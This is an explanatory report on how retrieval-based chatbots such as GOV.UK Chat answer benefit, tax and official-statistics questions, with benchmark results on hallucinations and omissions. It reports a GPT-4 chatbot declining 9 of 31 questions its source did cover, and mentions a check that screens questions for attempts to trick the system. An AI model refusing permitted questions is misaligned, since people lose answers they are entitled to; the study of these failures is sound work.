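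Finally, an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. GOV.UK Chat uses Amazon's Titan model for this and stores the results in a search index. Whenever an official publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the software, which splits, converts and indexes it. This should keep the index consistent with the website, but if a page on the website is outdated, the indexed text will be outdated too.

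### From the question to the passages

When the pensioner sends the question, the software first checks it for personal data and rejects it if it contains anything in the format of an email address, phone number or payment card number. The check works by pattern matching, so a harmless 16-digit reference number would probably count as a card number. A language model also checks whether the question is an attempt to trick the system into misbehaving.

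In the next step, routing, the model sorts the question by intent, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask the person to clarify it. The heating question doesn't look ambiguous, because it names a payment and gives a figure, and only someone who knows the rule would notice that it is the wrong figure. If routing happens before the search, as GDS's description suggests, the model has no official page to compare the question with, so it may never ask about other income.

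A government team found this kind of problem when it reviewed 200 real questions and answers from a RAG system connected to GOV.UK content. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk reports that a system can misinterpret what people need if it answers straight away, and recommends that it ask clarifying questions first. Kowalczyk also acknowledges that every extra question adds a step for someone who wanted a quick answer.

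For a question that GOV.UK can answer, the system converts the question into numbers with the same embedding model and finds the passages that match most closely. This method, called semantic search, can connect "heating payment" with "Winter Fuel Payment" even though the words differ. But it may also find passages about the Cold Weather Payment and the Warm Home Discount, two other British heating-cost schemes with different rules. If those passages take up all the top places, the right page never reaches the model. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that semantic search still mishandles some unusual cases, and has experimented with hybrid search, which typically also matches exact words.

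The system in Kowalczyk's review failed on a much simpler question. When asked for the State Pension age, it replied that it had no specific information, although the age was 66 for most people. It did link to the right service for checking a pension forecast. Kowalczyk does not explain why it failed. The search may have missed the right passage, or the collection may have contained only a link to an online calculator.

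Some departments have less control over the search. *DBT AI chatbot* describes a Department for Business and Trade chatbot for businesses that uses a list of public web addresses chosen by staff. It retrieves the content through Microsoft Bing's index, so the department does not decide how the pages are split or ranked.

GOV.UK Chat then re-ranks the passages. GDS reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and devised weights to favour more current and relevant content. It has not published the weights or the formula, but a simple version would multiply a passage's similarity to the question by the weight for its document type. If a press release from 2024 had a similarity of 0.82 and a weight of 0.6, its score would drop to 0.49, below current guidance with a similarity of 0.78 and a weight of 1. The order matters because the press release would give the rule for the winter of 2024/25, when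 only pensioners on certain benefits received the heating payment, and that rule would give the wrong answer today.

Weighting sources only by document type would not separate a current guidance page from an outdated one. An old source may also explain an error by Google, although nobody has established the cause. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes two officials on a search for the cost of setting up a charity. Google's AI overview gave £13 online or £40 by post. The officials contrasted this with the fee for incorporating a company, which had been £100 online or £124 by post since February 2026.

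### Writing and checking the reply

The model receives the passages in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information, such as the passage, page description and headings. GDS instructs the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance and to return it in a structured form with the sources it used. The version described in the October 2025 record used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GDS reports that these changes, together with prompts that have the model reason in steps, made answers significantly more accurate and complete.

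The model can still fill gaps in the retrieved text from memory, because GDS's instruction to ignore its training data does not remove what it learned. When a reader asked how the first pilot kept to GOV.UK content, Matthew Gregory, then the lead data scientist, replied that prompts had ensured the system relied "mainly" on the retrieved text. Suppose the passages give the £35,000 limit but do not explain how HMRC collects the money. The model might add a method it learned from a newspaper article, and the user could not easily tell which sentences came from GOV.UK.

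It can also merge rules for different groups or years. A carer might be told last year's earnings limit of £196 a week alongside this year's benefit rate. Both figures would come from official pages, but the combination would never have applied to anyone. This is more likely when an answer draws on several pages, and GOV.UK Chat is useful partly because it combines them.

Before the pensioner sees the reply, a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that it breaks. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page for developers, lists personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples, but the full list is private. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), the team added this check after testers produced problematic replies that the team did not think better prompts could prevent. A separate check for each rule would have been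 easier to inspect but slower and more expensive, so the team put all the rules in one check. It noted that false alarms would block good answers.

None of the published examples concerns a missing condition, so a bare "No" to the pensioner could pass. The check also affects speed. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in March 2026 that answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots. GDS is considering showing the start of a reply while the model writes the rest, but would first have to redesign some of its checks.

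GDS also scores answers during development. One of its automated measures has a weakness that chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, makes explicit. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and compares them with facts from the retrieved text. The score is:

1 − (contradicted claims ÷ all claims)

A claim that the text neither supports nor contradicts therefore does not lower the score. In one trial, a question about passports, the judging model had no source text and marked the claims as "idk" ("I don't know"), yet the answer got a perfect 1.0. A colleague later found a bug that kept the source text out of such trials, but an unsupported detail would not lower the score even with the text in place. This measure is more lenient than the faithfulness criterion of Valjakka and colleagues, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. GDS's other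 measures include factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that an answer contains. Factual recall can detect a missing condition if the model answer used for comparison includes it.

### What the tax group's tests suggest

In May 2026, LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions and described three of the replies in detail. Those replies may be examples of these failures, but outsiders can only infer the cause from the reply because they can't see which passages the system retrieved.

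In one question, an imagined saver who had received £5,000 in bank interest asked whether to file a tax return. The assistant explained that people must register for self assessment, the system for reporting income to HMRC, if their savings income is over £10,000. It added that other circumstances could still require a return, and described how HMRC collects tax from people who do not file one. LITRG found the reply comprehensive and useful. The question suits the design well because the published threshold applies to the kind of income the saver mentioned. The search probably found the right passage, and the model kept the conditions.

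The assistant did worse when asked about a house given to a sister, replying that no capital gains tax would arise. This tax applies to the rise in an asset's value when the owner disposes of it, and a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value. Someone who bought a house for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 has made a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes, even though they received no money. Reliefs can reduce or remove the bill, for example if the house was the giver's own home, but the assistant mentioned neither the rule nor the reliefs.

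The model most likely merged rules for different groups, since gifts between spouses usually carry no capital gains tax. Alternatively, the search may have missed the passage on gifts to other relatives, leaving the model to answer from memory. Splitting the page into pieces may also have separated a sentence about tax-free gifts from the heading that limited it to spouses. Better search would help if the model never received the relevant passage, but not if it received the passage and misapplied it.

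The reply to the pensioner is easier to diagnose. The caveat and link after its "No" were both right, so the search had probably worked and the relevant condition had probably reached the model. The assistant should have asked about other income, or at least stated the condition before its conclusion. It handled a similar gap well in the question about interest, so its design allows a good reply. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and three published replies are too few to show which behaviour is typical.

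*The model is not the service*, a 2026 Public Sector Network essay by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, retells a similar case reported by The Times. The newspaper asked about tax-free childcare, a government scheme that helps with childcare costs, for someone whose income was about to rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The assistant reportedly said that this person would keep the support because the scheme had no upper limit that mattered at that income. In fact, parents lose eligibility if they expect an adjusted net income (income after certain deductions) of more than £100,000. A rise to exactly £100,000 would not exceed the limit, so the conclusion may have been right. But a parent who relied on the explanation could accept another small rise and lose the support.

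### What a restricted source gains and costs

LITRG's tests cover only one system, so they can't show how much difference the official pages make. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao tested this more directly in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), using cancer information in Japan. They built six chatbots from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot searched only the Cancer Information Service, a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center, another used the top ten Google results, and a third had no source and relied on its training.

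The researchers gave each chatbot the same 62 questions in Japanese. The cancer website covered 31 of them, and the other 31 were on topics from a public question-and-answer site that the cancer website did not cover. The researchers instructed the models to say when they did not know an answer. One author classified the replies and consulted a more experienced physician about ambiguous ones. They counted invented names, incorrect information and potentially harmful claims without evidence as hallucinations.

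In this table, each group has 31 questions.

| Source and model | Covered: answered | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

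Across all 62 questions, GPT-4 hallucinated on 37% without a source, 13% with Google and 0% with the cancer website. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 40%, 23% and 3%. In a statistical model, the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the cancer website, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 17.5, so the size of the website's advantage is very uncertain. A true error rate of up to about 13% could also plausibly produce zero errors in 22 answers.

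With Google, GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 mainly because it answered fewer questions. When the two models answered, they hallucinated about equally often, in 27% and 28% of cases. On topics the cancer website did not cover, 17 of the 38 answers based on Google contained hallucinations, a higher share than the 21 of 62 from the chatbots without a source. The numbers are small and the chatbots did not answer the same questions, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that searching the open web reduced hallucinations on those topics. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search results contained misinformation.

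The chatbots restricted to the cancer website declined all 31 questions outside its coverage, as intended, although some replies directed people to a consultation centre. More worryingly, GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website did answer. The researchers suggest that the search failed or that the database was badly structured, yet GPT-3.5 used the same database and declined only one. Either GPT-4 was more cautious with much the same passages, or GPT-3.5 filled some gaps from memory. GPT-3.5 answered eight more of the covered questions than GPT-4, but two of its 30 answers contained hallucinations. GPT-4's caution may well be preferable for questions about cancer treatment, but a library could reasonably prefer GPT-3.5.

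The comparison does not completely isolate source quality, because the chatbots searched the cancer website and Google in different ways. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, and current models would probably do better. Half of the questions also came from the website's own content, which probably made them easier to match than a question like the pensioner's. Still, the gap between a trusted source and no source is too large for these details to explain.

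### When part of an answer is worse than an invention

An obvious invention is easier for readers to catch than an incomplete answer. A pensioner told to use form WFP-60 will search for it, find nothing and perhaps become suspicious. But every sentence in an incomplete answer may match the linked page, so a reader can notice the missing condition only by already knowing about it or by reading the page. The consultancy's essay makes the same point about the childcare reply, calling incomplete answers a more difficult problem than an obvious hallucination.

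Such answers are also hard for the system to catch. A check for contradictions misses them because leaving out the rule on other income doesn't contradict anything. A stricter check for unsupported claims may miss them too. To detect the omission, a check would need the full rule and some information about which conditions could apply to the person asking. A pensioner with a part-time job needs the missing rule, but has as little reason to read past "No" as one with no other income.

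GDS nevertheless offers partial answers on purpose. When GOV.UK does not contain a complete answer, the assistant gives what it can and directs the person to the most relevant guidance. GDS describes this as a balance between helpfulness and accuracy, and says that a partial response that acknowledges its limits, or no answer at all, is better than misleading information. An example from Kowalczyk supports this policy. A system asked for a Scout group's accounts said it could not answer and suggested a freedom of information request. It could have pointed to the charity register, where anyone can look up a charity's total income and spending.

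The policy depends on the answer acknowledging that it is partial. An answer that opens with "If your pension is your only income, no" is partial in the way GDS intends. "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" is also partial, but the reader can't see that, even if a caveat appears further down. Opening with the condition adds only a few words, which is a much smaller drawback than declining the question. But the assistant can only do this if it has found the condition and recognised that the question doesn't say whether it is met.

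## Wrong figures from official statistics

People who ask for a statistic often don't specify which one they mean. For example, several official figures could answer the question "What was UK GDP in 1973?" If a chatbot gives one without saying which it is, the reader may mistake it for another, even though the number is genuine.

### Why a number is harder than a paragraph

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a period. Anyone looking up GDP for 1973 has to decide at least five things.

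| Point | Some possible answers |
|---|---|
| Measure | A sum in pounds, growth since the previous quarter, or growth since a year earlier |
| Prices | The prices of the time, or prices adjusted for inflation |
| Seasonal adjustment | Raw figures, or figures without the usual seasonal pattern |
| Territory | The UK, Great Britain, or England alone |
| Vintage | The first estimate, or one of the later revisions |

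Some of these choices change the number a lot. If output in pounds rises by 10% in a year when prices rise by 7%, growth is 10% before adjusting for inflation but only about 2.8% after.

A growth rate has one correct value in each series, whereas an assistant can word a rule about the heating payment correctly in dozens of ways. A wrong digit also doesn't make a growth rate look odd. In an example from Tebrake's slides, an AI tool put government debt at 117.1% of GDP. The source was the October 2024 edition of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular publication of forecasts and country data. It gave 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt, which subtracts financial assets that governments hold. The tool's figure fell between the two, so someone who half remembered either one would probably have accepted it.

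Any given figure in a statistical table appears on few web pages, so the singleton theorem predicts that a model answering from memory will invent many such figures.

### What general chatbots returned

For their March 2026 IMF paper on StatGPT, Tebrake and three colleagues used the same prompt 25 times to ask ChatGPT for "a table of economic growth rates for the G7 countries" from 2018 to 2025, with the data taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. The prompt named the publication, the countries and the years, so it was much more specific than the question about 1973.

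| How they asked | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

Each table covers seven countries and eight years, so it contains 56 growth rates. The percentages presumably count individual rates, since 34% of ten tables is not a whole number. At 17% accuracy, an average table would have nine or ten correct rates, and the rest would be wrong. Even if a tool got each rate right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, only about 6% of its tables would have no mistakes.

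The last result is the most surprising, because the model had the right document and still got most of the figures wrong. The small drop from 17% to 14% may be chance, as there were only five runs. Runs in one conversation also influence each other, because the model can see its earlier tables. But loading the document clearly did not solve the problem. For people who have only a general chatbot, the paper suggests a series of prompts that starts broadly, moves to a particular dataset and only then asks for the figures.

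In the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), data scientists Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness tested a range of chatbots and search tools on an older and more obscure statistic. On 4 and 5 June 2025 they asked for the UK's percentage change in GDP in each quarter of 1973, expecting only a few specialist websites to have figures from so long before the web. They treated the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as the correct source.

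| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Google search summary, first figure given | 9.6% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

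Perplexity's answer showed the economy growing all year, although the official series shows it shrinking in the second half. Nellis and Furness considered all the answers believable, but a reader who compounds the quarterly rates can rule out Google's. The official rates compound to growth of about 3.7% over the year, whereas the Google figures in the table compound to about 28%. Google also gave a second figure for each of the last two quarters, 3.4% and 13.2%. The correct ONS page was the first search result on the same screen.

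ChatGPT's slight error is harder to detect. It used an ONS page whose data ended in 2018. The ONS had since revised the first two quarters by 0.1 percentage points each but left the old page online at an almost identical address. ChatGPT's outdated figures matched their official source, so a groundedness check would have passed them. Nellis told Research Live that old pages with outdated figures were the main cause of the errors (*Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*).

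Other attempts failed without giving a wrong figure. Claude found the right ONS page but opened the annual data instead of the quarterly data, and gave no answer. When Nellis and Furness asked ChatGPT again on a later day, it declined to answer and explained how to do the calculation.

The test used one question and only a few runs per tool, so it shows several kinds of error but not how often each occurs. The researchers had thought GDP would be simple to ask for, and their prompt did not specify which prices or seasonal adjustment to use. Nellis admitted afterwards that "there are lots of different GDPs" and that they had wanted the one they considered most common.

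### Letting a database supply the number

Because StatGPT's model only writes a query, it never has to remember the figure or read it off a page. For the 1973 question, a system of this type would work roughly as follows:

1. The model compares the question with descriptions of the available datasets and picks one, in this case the quarterly national accounts.
2. It chooses a code for each dimension of the dataset, such as country, measure, prices and seasonal adjustment, and adds the dates.
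3. Ordinary software sends these choices to the agency as a query.
4. The agency's database returns the stored values and their labels.
5. The assistant shows the values with the name of the series, the period, the unit and the date of the data.

StatGPT writes its queries in SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), an international standard for requesting statistics and describing them, including their units and how they were calculated. An SDMX query identifies a series by listing its codes in a fixed order. A simplified query for the 1973 question might be Q.GB.GDP.REAL.SA.GROWTH, whose codes stand for quarterly data, the UK, GDP, inflation adjustment, seasonal adjustment and growth on the previous quarter. If the model makes up a code, the database returns an error or nothing, rather than a made-up growth rate.

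A small risk of error remains in StatGPT's last step, in which, according to the Market Research Society, a language model writes the answer from the returned data. The model could put a value beside the wrong year, although copying four numbers is far easier than recalling them. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026) describes a design that removes this risk. The software company Cantabular uses a model only to translate a question into a query on confidential individual records. Established statistical software does the calculations, protects people's privacy and displays the results. The drawback is that users have to interpret the resulting table themselves.

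According to the IMF, StatGPT retrieves the exact published figures "every time". Even if it does, the query can select the wrong series. If a reader wants growth adjusted for inflation but the query specifies nominal growth, the database will return the exact published nominal figure, which doesn't answer the reader's question.

### Choosing the wrong series

*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models choose data, using more than 2,000 English and Dutch tables from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. The models had to write queries in SQL, a common database language, which presents much the same difficulties as SDMX.

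One question asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The model has to find the right table among more than 1,000 and work out that "small" corresponds to the code A041906, which means fewer than 101 pupils. Another code covers schools with 101 to 201 pupils, which some people would also call small. The expected answer is 13,755, the total enrolment in all schools with fewer than 101 pupils, averaged over the two years. But the wording could equally mean the average number of students per school, which would be below 101.

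Finding the right table was a major obstacle. A separate search program, trained by the researchers for the task, gave each model its five best matches. Those five lacked at least one necessary table for 35% of the English questions and 44% of the Dutch ones. Many tables are almost identical. For instance, regional statistics may have a separate table for each year because municipalities merge, and only the year in the description distinguishes them.

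When the researchers supplied the right tables instead, GPT 6 Sol, the best of the four models they tested, still chose exactly the right data for only 70% of the questions. They also scored the overlap between the numbers each model returned and the correct ones, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). On English questions, GPT 6 Sol scored 0.74 with the right tables and 0.52 when it relied on the search. On Dutch questions, the scores were 0.64 and 0.42.

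The benchmark's scores for fully correct answers are much worse. No model scored above 16%, even with the right tables, though this partly reflects differences in how the models formatted correct answers. In each run, between 17% and 53% of the questions had an answer with exactly the right data and values that still failed. The questions are also unusual because software combined tables and measures at random. GPT-4.1 then drafted the wording, and four experts from the statistical office checked it. Members of the public would ask more often about inflation or unemployment, where the right table is probably easier to find but the question may be vaguer.

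Even in the right table, a label may not mean what a reader expects. One Dutch table counts biomass as green energy and another leaves it out. The method for calculating electricity prices in the Dutch consumer price index changed in 2023, so a comparison across that year may partly reflect the change in method. A model can detect these differences only from the metadata.

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) named the dataset in every task, so Claude Sonnet 5 did not have to search for it. The model had to write a short program that fetched data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and calculated the answer. The 30 tasks included the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates and household consumption as a share of GDP. An answer counted as exactly right only if the program ran and the dataset, filters (choices of category, such as an age group),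 layout, values and unit were all correct. The model attempted every task three times under each of four conditions.

| What the model received | Program ran | Exactly right | Wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the name of the dataset | 79% | 28% | 65% |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset | 77% | 51% | 33% |
| Description, and up to two retries with error messages | 100% | 77% | 23% |
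| Description, and up to two retries without error messages | 97% | 77% | 21% |

The description listed the dataset's codes and explained its units, but contained no answers. It cut the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4 out of 90. Retries then helped by about as much again. Including the error messages in retries brought no measurable gain over resending the same request, although with only 30 tasks the study could have missed a modest effect. A program triggers an error message when it crashes or prints its output in the wrong form, but not when it uses the total population instead of the labour force.

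Even in the best conditions, about one in five programs that ran gave an answer that was wrong in some respect, with no warning. How much this matters to a reader depends on the error. Of the 21 wrong answers in the third condition, nine had the wrong layout, six the wrong unit, four the wrong values and two the wrong filters. Layout may matter little to a person, but Necula classified each answer by the first check it failed, so some of those nine could also have contained wrong values. Units matter more, because a rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 25%, and an answer that confuses the two is badly wrong.

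Strict marking also affected this study. In a first version, Necula did not tell the model how to label rankings or units, and the third condition scored 53%. Stating the required format raised the score to 77% with the same model and tasks. Low scores on tests like these may therefore reflect errors in the format rather than in the statistics.

Software can catch some of the remaining mistakes. The Dutch benchmark uses its metadata to reject a query that adds percentages from different measures or combines a weight with a sum of money. Necula recommends an independent check that compares the dataset, codes, unit and calculation with a written specification of the task. This check works only if someone has specified the task. In Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn that a system with poor metadata may treat "inflation" as whichever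 indicator is easiest to reach. If someone asks only for "inflation", no check on the query can establish which indicator they meant.

The assistant can ask which figure the user wants, or state which one it has chosen. For example, it could write, "UK GDP fell by 0.4% in the fourth quarter of 1973 compared with the third, after adjusting for inflation and seasonal patterns (ONS, figures as of June 2025)." Someone who wanted growth over the whole year would see that this was a different figure. The label is longer than the number, and a margin of error would make it longer still, but readers need it to check the number.

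### Making official data readable by machines

Statistical offices have known for some time that people will ask chatbots for official figures. In 2024, much of the offices' own work with generative AI was internal. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 41 national and international organisations, 46% of which were using or testing generative AI to process data. During 2025 and 2026, several offices began examining how outside AI systems read what they publish.

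The US Department of Commerce issued guidelines in January 2025 that call for data to be "machine-understandable" as well as machine-readable, according to NISS's *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data*. A spreadsheet with a column called A041906 is machine-readable, because software can open it and extract the numbers. It becomes machine-understandable when the file also states that the code means schools with fewer than 101 pupils. FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods, made the same case in 2025, calling for agencies to provide detailed context for each item of data.

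The Dutch and Eurostat results support this, since both show how much depends on descriptions. A US project to build a tool that measures how well models answer questions about federal data supports it too. America's DataHub reports from the project that AI systems often miss important context in metadata, footnotes and documentation. Publishing a footnote in a separate file is therefore not enough, and America's DataHub recommends linking data more closely to its descriptions. NCSES's *Core Features and Prototypes* describes another US toolkit, which estimates what percentage of a statistical agency's website is ready for AI tools to use.

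Many agencies are also testing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. An agency runs an MCP server, which offers a model a set of operations. A basic server can list the agency's datasets, describe them and fetch a table. MCP can work with SDMX, which specifies how to describe and request statistics, by giving many different chatbots a common way to send those requests.

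The clearest results come from a pilot by fellows of the U.S. Digital Corps, a federal technology programme. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini on CDC PLACES, which has local health statistics, and USAspending, which records federal spending. Without a special connection to the data, accuracy was 2.1% on the health data and 0% on the spending data. FedScoop reports that accuracy rose to 95% across both when the models were connected through MCP servers.

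In the official announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) write that accuracy improved "by 95%". Taken literally, that would raise 2.1% to only about 4%, so they probably meant what FedScoop wrote. The starting scores are for ChatGPT and Gemini, but a chart in the pilot report compares Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the server. Part of the rise could therefore come from the change of model, although Claude retrieved health data almost perfectly when it was connected to the server.

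America's DataHub (2026) reports an even higher score for a prototype US federal statistics chatbot that combines a language model with a large data store. It lists "100% accuracy on statistical data return" among the project's lessons. Both results are good evidence that a direct connection to the data fixes retrieval, but weaker evidence about vague requests, because a tester must decide which figure a question calls for before marking the answer right or wrong.

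International organisations want to extend such connections across countries. At a 2025 conference, the sponsors of the SDMX standard agreed to work together on making official statistics usable by AI. In their SDMX joint statement, they promise to investigate MCP and a Global Trusted Data Commons, which the IMF paper describes as a comprehensive index of official statistics that AI systems could search. The World Bank is adopting MCP for its development data, according to eTrade for all. These commitments and early systems do not yet have published accuracy figures.

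Coverage is uneven for now. When Nellis and Furness wrote about StatGPT in 2025, it drew on international collections but was not connected to Nomis or the UK Data Service, two British services that already accepted SDMX queries. They had seen only demonstrations of StatGPT and recommended connecting it to the British data for testing. An index would also have to deal with old versions. If it included both ONS pages on 1973 without marking one as superseded, a model could still choose the wrong one.

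### Whether current models still get figures wrong

The worst scores come from models that developers have since replaced. Nellis and Furness noticed changes from one day to the next. Google's chatbot and search summary disagreed in June 2025 but gave consistent answers when they went back in September.

The two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models and still found errors, but the errors had changed. Several of the 1973 answers look like guesses. In the Eurostat study, the programs fetched real data, and most of the remaining mistakes were in how they selected, calculated or presented it. Tools seem to have replaced many invented figures with real figures in the wrong unit or from the wrong category. That is progress, but the new errors may not be easier for a reader to spot.

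Neither study shows the best that current systems can do, because Necula turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and Lageweg and colleagues gave each model five tables and no way to search for others. An assistant that could open a table, check which year it covered and search again if the year was wrong would probably avoid some of these mistakes. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Necula's 360 runs cost about $6.48, less than two cents each.

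More capable tools will help less with a question that has several right answers. Tools also help only when the chatbot uses them. Nellis and Furness ran Meta's Llama 3.1 without web access and asked it about 1973 four times in one conversation. Its figure for the first quarter was 0.5%, then −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7%. A newer model with a perfect connection to the ONS runs the same risk whenever it answers from memory.

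## How often answers about public services are wrong

Measuring how often chatbots get public information wrong takes many questions, correct answers to compare with and a rule for marking, so a few bad answers about 1973 or the heating payment aren't enough. Since 2025, researchers, the UK government and several American organisations have measured this. They found error rates from about 5% to almost half, and much of that spread comes from what they asked and how they marked the answers.

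### Questions made from GOV.UK

Majithia and colleagues, from the Open Data Institute, NASA and several universities, ran the most detailed of these tests on British guidance. Their dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 questions with prepared answers, drawn from 2,781 GOV.UK pages on subjects such as benefits, tax, driving and immigration.

The researchers gave each page to Qwen 2.5 72B, an open language model from Alibaba, and had it make up a UK resident with an age, a job, an income and a level of education. The model then wrote a question this person might ask and an answer based only on the page. Questions written by models tend to be stiffer than real ones, so the researchers based the style on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. One question is about how to book a driving theory test, and another is from an employer who owes a worker a tax refund and can't afford to pay it.

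In February 2026 the researchers published results for 11 models. Seven answered 7,355 questions each, and the other four, all ChatGPT models, answered a sample of 500 because access to them was limited. None of the models could search the web, so the test measured how much government guidance they had retained from training. The researchers instructed them to give concise, factual answers in simple English.

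### Marking an answer claim by claim

The researchers first used a small classifier to identify abstentions. They excluded a reply from the scoring if the classifier labelled it an abstention with at least 92.5% confidence. When they checked the labels, they found that it had mistaken about one valid answer in 150 for an abstention.

A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each remaining reply into separate claims. It had already split the prepared answer, or reference, into separate facts. Finally it compared each claim with the reference and marked it as supported only if the reference backed it up. The score combines two fractions:

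precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference (counted as 1 if it comes to more than 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of facts in the reference. F1@K runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both fractions are high.

Suppose the reference for the pensioner's question has four facts: HMRC takes back the heating payment if income is above £35,000, total income counts, a partner's income doesn't, and HMRC usually collects the money through the tax code. A chatbot's reply makes six claims. Three match the reference, covering the limit, the partner's income and the tax code. Two are invented, a 60-day deadline and a form called WFP-60. The sixth correctly states when the payments arrive, but the reference doesn't mention this, so the claim lowers the score as much as an invented one does. Precision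 is 3/6, or 0.5, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75, so F1@K is 0.6.

The researchers also measured verbosity, the number of claims in the reply minus the number of facts in the reference. Here it is 6 − 4, or +2.

### What the 11 models scored

| Model | Abstained | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Extra claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 17 |
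| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 8 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8 |
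| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 6 |

The models almost never abstained. The classifier wrongly flags about 0.7% of valid answers as abstentions, so its errors alone could explain most of the rates in the table. Only Kimi K2's abstention rate was clearly higher.

Typical answers scored well, but a minority scored very badly, which pulled every model's mean below its median. At least three-quarters of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.85, for example, so the rest must have been poor to bring its mean down to 0.81. Its mean and standard deviation would be the same if about one answer in seven had scored zero and the others 0.94. The real scores surely varied more than that, but the pattern must have been similar.

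The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives about one answer in 24 scoring zero, with the others at 0.91. Its typical answer was slightly worse than ChatGPT 5.2's, but it failed badly much less often. Someone with a single question about a benefit would probably prefer the model that fails badly less often, but the medians don't show which one that is. Majithia and colleagues consider this long tail of bad answers a serious barrier to trust, since nothing warns users which questions the model will get badly wrong.

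The researchers then repeated the test with three sample questions and answers in the prompt. Mean scores fell for six models and rose for five, although the researchers had expected the samples to help. Six models gave shorter replies, and five of them scored lower. Four others gave longer replies and scored higher. The researchers conclude that these models' shorter replies leave out information that GOV.UK supports. That may be true, but some of the pattern could also come from the formula. A longer reply can include more supported claims, and each one raises recall until their number reaches the number of facts in the reference.

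### Problems with the benchmark

The rarity of "I don't know" is hard to interpret here. Qwen wrote every question from a page that answers it, and its instructions allowed only questions about definite information, so a model that knew the guidance perfectly would have had no reason to abstain. Abstaining would have been better only when the model's answer was wrong. For ChatGPT 5.2 that might have been one question in seven, and it abstained on only 0.2%, so the criticism that models abstain too rarely still has some force. Testing how models handle questions that have no answer would require questions of that kind.

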